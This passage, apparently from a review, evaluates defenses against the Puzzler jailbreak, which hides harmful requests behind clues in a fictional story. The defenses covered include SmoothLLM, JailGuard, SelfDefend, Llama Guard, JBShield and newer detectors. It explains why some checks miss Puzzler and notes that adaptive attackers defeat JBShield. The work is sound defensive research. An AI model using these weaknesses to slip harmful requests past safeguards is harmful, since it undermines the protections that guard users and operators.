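
Chang and colleagues tested Puzzler against two published detectors, SmoothLLM and JailGuard. Both make several slightly altered copies of a prompt, send them to the target model and compare the replies. SmoothLLM flags the prompt as a jailbreak if the model refuses most of the copies. JailGuard turns the replies into numerical vectors and flags the prompt if the vectors differ widely, so a few refusals among many compliant answers can be enough to flag it.

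The table shows the share of each attack's prompts that the detectors caught, averaged over the two sets of requests.

| Attack | SmoothLLM | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzler | 4% | 38% |
| TAP | 26% | 56% |
| PAIR | 30% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 52% | 80% |
| Text continuation | 76% | 98% |
| Character role play | 98% | 94% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 100% | 100% |

JailGuard and SmoothLLM both need the target model to refuse some copies of the prompt, and the commercial models hardly ever refused Puzzler. Suppose a detector makes ten copies and the model refuses each with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one refusal, which JailGuard could detect, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The chance of six or more refusals, the majority that SmoothLLM requires, is about 1 in 7,000.

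SmoothLLM also did little to stop Puzzler. It works best on jailbreaks that append gibberish tuned by an algorithm, which small changes can spoil. Puzzler's clues are ordinary English, which a model can still read with a few letters out of place. Wang and colleagues confirmed the result in their own tests, with SmoothLLM swapping 10 percent of the characters. Puzzler still succeeded 88 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 99 or 100 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and both Llama 2 models, nearly the same rates as with no defense. SmoothLLM also added an average of 22 seconds to each reply.

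Chang and colleagues ran the detectors only on jailbreak prompts, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 100 percent. The high scores for the handwritten attacks also warrant caution, because the GPT-4 models refused most of those prompts without any detector. The paper does not say which target model supplied the replies.

### A second model that reads the prompt

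SelfDefend, which Wang and colleagues designed, sends each prompt to the target model and, at the same time, to a second model that only checks the prompt, so it doesn't rely on the target to refuse. The system holds back the target's answer until the check is finished. If the checker finds no problem, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal that identifies the harmful part.

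Wang and colleagues wrote two instructions for the checker. In the passage check, the checker must pick out any part of the prompt that might violate its safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak the model. In the intent check, it must sum up the true intent of the request in one sentence and then judge that summary. The instruction for the intent check also includes two worked examples.

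In the main test, each model guarded a copy of itself. These are Puzzler's success rates:

| Defense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90% |
| Passage check | 96% | 26% |
| Intent check | 22% | 28% |

The GPT-4 results are the best evidence that Puzzler exploits a gap between recognizing a harmful prompt and refusing it. The passage check lowered the number of successes from 90 to 26 out of 100. GPT-4 had complied with the other 64 prompts when asked to answer them, but it flagged them when asked to check them. Its ordinary safety training added very little protection, since the target model refused only one of the 27 prompts that the checker missed.

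With the passage check, GPT-3.5 missed 72 to 100 percent of the prompts from every attack in the study, not just Puzzler. It did much better with the intent check, possibly because it summarized the request first or because it was given worked examples.

GPT-4 is expensive to run on every prompt, so Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, with one version for each check. They collected GPT-4's verdicts on about 39,000 prompts from an Anthropic data set of prompts written by people to probe a model for harmful behavior, and used most of the verdicts for training. With the passage version, Puzzler succeeded 7 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 9 percent on Llama-2-7B and 12 percent on Mistral-7B. With the intent version, the rates ranged from 14 to 23 percent.

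Differences of a few points between these rates mean little. The passage version's miss rate varied from 7 to 13 percent across target models, even though the checker does not use the target's answers and Puzzler does not tailor its prompts to the target.

### Guard models and the cost of false alarms

A guard model is a separate model that checks prompts or answers for harm. Wang and colleagues tested three generations of Meta's Llama Guard and a perplexity filter, which blocks text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict. The table compares these with the SelfDefend checkers working without help from the target model's refusals, in the tests with GPT-4 as the target. The normal prompts are 805 everyday questions and coding tasks from a collection called AlpacaEval.

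| Checker | Puzzler prompts missed | Normal prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard | 93% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4, intent check | 36% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4, passage check | 27% | 3.2% |
| Trained checker, intent | 19% | 0.5% |
| Trained checker, passage | 12% | 3.1% |

The perplexity filter failed for much the same reason as SmoothLLM. It stops gibberish, and Puzzler's prompts read like normal prose.

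The first Llama Guard and the trained SelfDefend checkers all started from Llama-2-7B, so the base model can't explain why Llama Guard missed 93 percent and the SelfDefend checkers missed 12 and 19 percent. Wang and colleagues credit their method, which makes the checker find the harmful part before it gives a verdict. The training data could be another reason, since Llama Guard's developers used about 14,000 examples, less than half as many as Wang and colleagues.

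Small differences in the last column matter because most prompts are harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a Puzzler attack. Out of 100,000 prompts, the trained passage checker would catch 88 of the 100 attacks but also block about 3,100 normal prompts, so only 1 in 36 blocked prompts would be an attack. The intent checker would catch 81 attacks and block about 500 normal prompts, so roughly 1 in 7 blocked prompts would be an attack. A company might reasonably prefer the intent checker even though it would miss seven more attacks.

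AlpacaEval is also an easy test because few of its prompts probably come from people writing a crime novel or asking how to protect a shop from thieves. A defense against Puzzler is most likely to inconvenience those people.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results from the first Llama Guard, which caught between 49 and 77 percent of their Puzzler prompts. Wang and colleagues used it to check only prompts, but Zhang and colleagues probably used it to check answers too, because its detection rate changed with the target model even for attacks that use the same prompts on every target. An answer that spells out a harmful plan should be easier to recognize than a set of clues.

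### Reminders and examples

Some defenses give the target model extra instructions without using a checker. Zhang and colleagues tested a reminder, placed before and after the user's prompt, that the model should be responsible and avoid harmful content. It cut Puzzler's success rate from 95 percent to zero on Llama-2-7B and from 45 percent to zero on Llama-3-8B. It made no difference on Mistral-7B or either Vicuna model. The Llama models evidently had a latent tendency to refuse that a couple of sentences could trigger. Vicuna's developers trained it to follow instructions but, unlike Llama's, did not train it further on human preferences, which may be why the reminder had no effect on it.

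Another approach, in-context defense, shows the model an example of a harmful request and a refusal. On Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced Puzzler's success rate to zero, while Wang and colleagues still measured 100 percent. The two groups used different examples and judges, and neither paper explains the gap. On GPT-4, Wang and colleagues found that the defense lowered the rate from 90 to 64 percent.

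SafeDecoding, which uses a specially trained copy of the model to make safe words more likely as the model writes its answer, was just as inconsistent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it stopped Puzzler completely on Vicuna-13B but raised Puzzler's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 45 to 95 percent.

### Are the clues openly harmful?

Wang and colleagues expected the intent checker to work better than the trained passage checker on indirect attacks, because these attacks have no harmful passage to find. It did work better on DrAttack, which succeeded 58 percent of the time when the passage checker guarded GPT-4 and 17 percent when the intent checker did. But Puzzler succeeded less often with the passage checker (7 percent) than with the intent checker (14 percent). Wang and colleagues attribute this to Puzzler's prompts, which "include offensive content", namely the clues.

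This seems to conflict with the claim that Puzzler hides its intent, but the two can be partly reconciled because a clue can be suspicious without stating the goal. For example, "He'll need an alibi for Saturday" suggests wrongdoing but doesn't reveal what somebody plans to do.

Another measurement by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They compared the text that each trained checker picked out with the original harmful request and scored how similar the two were in meaning. For attacks that state the request in English, the passages scored between 0.90 and 0.98. For Puzzler the score was only 0.73, so the checker had found something objectionable that was not just a rewording of the request. The intent checker's summaries scored somewhat higher, at 0.79. These scores cover only the prompts that the checkers caught.

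But some of the passages may not have been clues. The passage check also covers jailbreak intentions, so a checker could have flagged the fictional story around the clues. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The evidence is enough to reject the strongest version of Chang and colleagues' claim. A 7-billion-parameter model can flag Puzzler's prompts about nine times out of ten by pointing to a passage, so the prompts do not look innocent. Puzzler does conceal the exact goal, and that was enough to get past the safety training of the time.

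### Changing the model's internal state

JBShield, from Zhang and colleagues, works inside the target model. Each layer of the model turns every token of a prompt into a long list of numbers. JBShield uses the list for the last token, because that list reflects everything that came before.

To calibrate the defense, the researchers take 30 harmless prompts, 30 plain harmful requests and 30 jailbreak prompts. They pair harmful requests with harmless prompts at random, subtract one point from the other, and find the single direction that best accounts for the differences. This is the "harmful" direction, **v**ₕ. The "jailbreak" direction, **v**ⱼ, comes from comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful requests in the same way. JBShield flags a new prompt *x* if both of these conditions hold:

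cos(**e**(*x*) − **b**, **v**ₕ) ≥ Tₕ

cos(**e′**(*x*) − **h**, **v**ⱼ) ≥ Tⱼ

Here **e**(*x*) and **e′**(*x*) are the prompt's points at the two layers that best separate the categories, **b** is the average point for harmless prompts, and **h** is the average point for harmful requests. The cosine is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The calibration prompts also set the thresholds Tₕ and Tⱼ.

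When JBShield flags a prompt, it adds some of the harmful direction to the model's internal state and subtracts some of the jailbreak direction. This is meant to make the model treat the prompt more like a plain harmful request, which it would normally refuse.

This defense reduced Puzzler's success rate to zero on all five models. The study probably used only 20 prompts per model, so the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. No other defense in the study stopped Puzzler on every model.

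Zhang and colleagues also switched off each of the two adjustments in turn. On the Llama models, either one was enough to stop Puzzler. On Mistral-7B, neither had any effect alone and Puzzler succeeded every time, but using both stopped it completely. On the Vicuna models, subtracting the jailbreak direction was enough, but adding only the harmful direction left Puzzler with success rates of 20 and 45 percent.

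#### What JBShield may be detecting

The perfect results depend on calibrating JBShield with examples of Puzzler. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on other attacks and tested it on Mistral-7B, its F1 score for Puzzler dropped below 0.2. For a detector, that score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed.

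Accuracy in the same test was about 0.75, which seems too high for such a low F1 score. If the test had used equal numbers of harmless and Puzzler prompts, as the paper describes, that accuracy would have put F1 at 0.67 or higher. The figures do fit a test with 20 Puzzler prompts and the 820 harmless prompts left over from calibration. JBShield would then have made 210 errors, at least 190 of them false alarms, and flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the low score to false alarms.

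Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that the JBShield detector implicitly relies on the defender knowing which family of attack to expect. They also found that an attacker who knows how the detector works can defeat it.

Even with the right calibration, JBShield may be detecting Puzzler's template more than the prompts' harmful intent. Zhang and colleagues tried a much simpler detector that only measures how close a prompt's point is to the average points for harmless and harmful prompts. Its F1 score averaged 0.62 across all the attacks. On Puzzler, it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 and beat JBShield on three of the five models. The only other attacks it detected so consistently were requests in Zulu and in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Those prompts look nothing like normal English questions, and Puzzler's prompts could stand out in a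 similar way because they all share one fictional frame.

The researchers also looked up the words closest to each direction inside the models. For plain harmful requests to Mistral-7B, these included "caution" and "warning". For Puzzler, they were mostly fragments with no clear meaning, and on Vicuna-7B they included "step" and "setup". Llama-2-7B was the only model where Puzzler's nearest words suggested a refusal, with "unable" and "Cannot". Zhang and colleagues conclude that models generally recognize harmful meaning in jailbreaks, but Puzzler is a weak example. A model can evidently object to the clues when asked to check them, as GPT-4 did, without showing an obvious warning signal while preparing to answer.

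A defense that relies on the template could also block harmless fiction. Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play jailbreaks made with AutoDAN and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. JBShield still flagged about 81 percent of the edited prompts on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, but fewer than 10 percent on the other three models. On direct questions that only sound dangerous, its false-alarm rate averaged 2 percent.

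### Newer work on concealed intent

Research from 2026 has tried to make detection less dependent on known attacks. Farzam and colleagues trained a small network to separate a prompt's goal from its framing inside a language model. Their detector, FrameShield, learns the normal framing of harmless prompts and flags prompts that depart from it. This step needs no examples of the particular attack, and it uses a threshold that would flag about 5 percent of harmless prompts.

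On eight models, the version of FrameShield that chooses the most informative layer had an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.75 for JBShield. On Llama-3-8B the difference was only one point. JBShield had averaged 0.95 in its developers' tests, so its lower accuracy here is another sign that it works poorly on unfamiliar framings.

These tests used variations on prompts from PAIR and did not include Puzzler. FrameShield might detect Puzzler's fictional frame, but its training examples all contain a stated goal. Nobody has shown that it can separate the goal from the framing when the goal is only implied.

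One part of the defense in *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a prompt to a structured outline, rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone and checks whether anything important is missing, because a request hidden in code or scattered across a prompt may be lost in the process. Another part checks the original prompt for harmful intent.

With Qwen2.5-72B running the defense, the success rate of attacks from the JBB benchmark fell from 29.3 to 10.0 percent, and that of CodeAttack, which hides requests in programming tasks, fell from 15.2 to 0.1 percent. The defense wrongly blocked 2.2 percent of AlpacaEval's normal prompts and 1.6 percent of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Yin and colleagues do not include Puzzler in these main results. Puzzler's clues are complete sentences that could pass through the outline intact. The rebuilding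 step would then have nothing to restore, and the defense would have to infer the goal through the direct reading.
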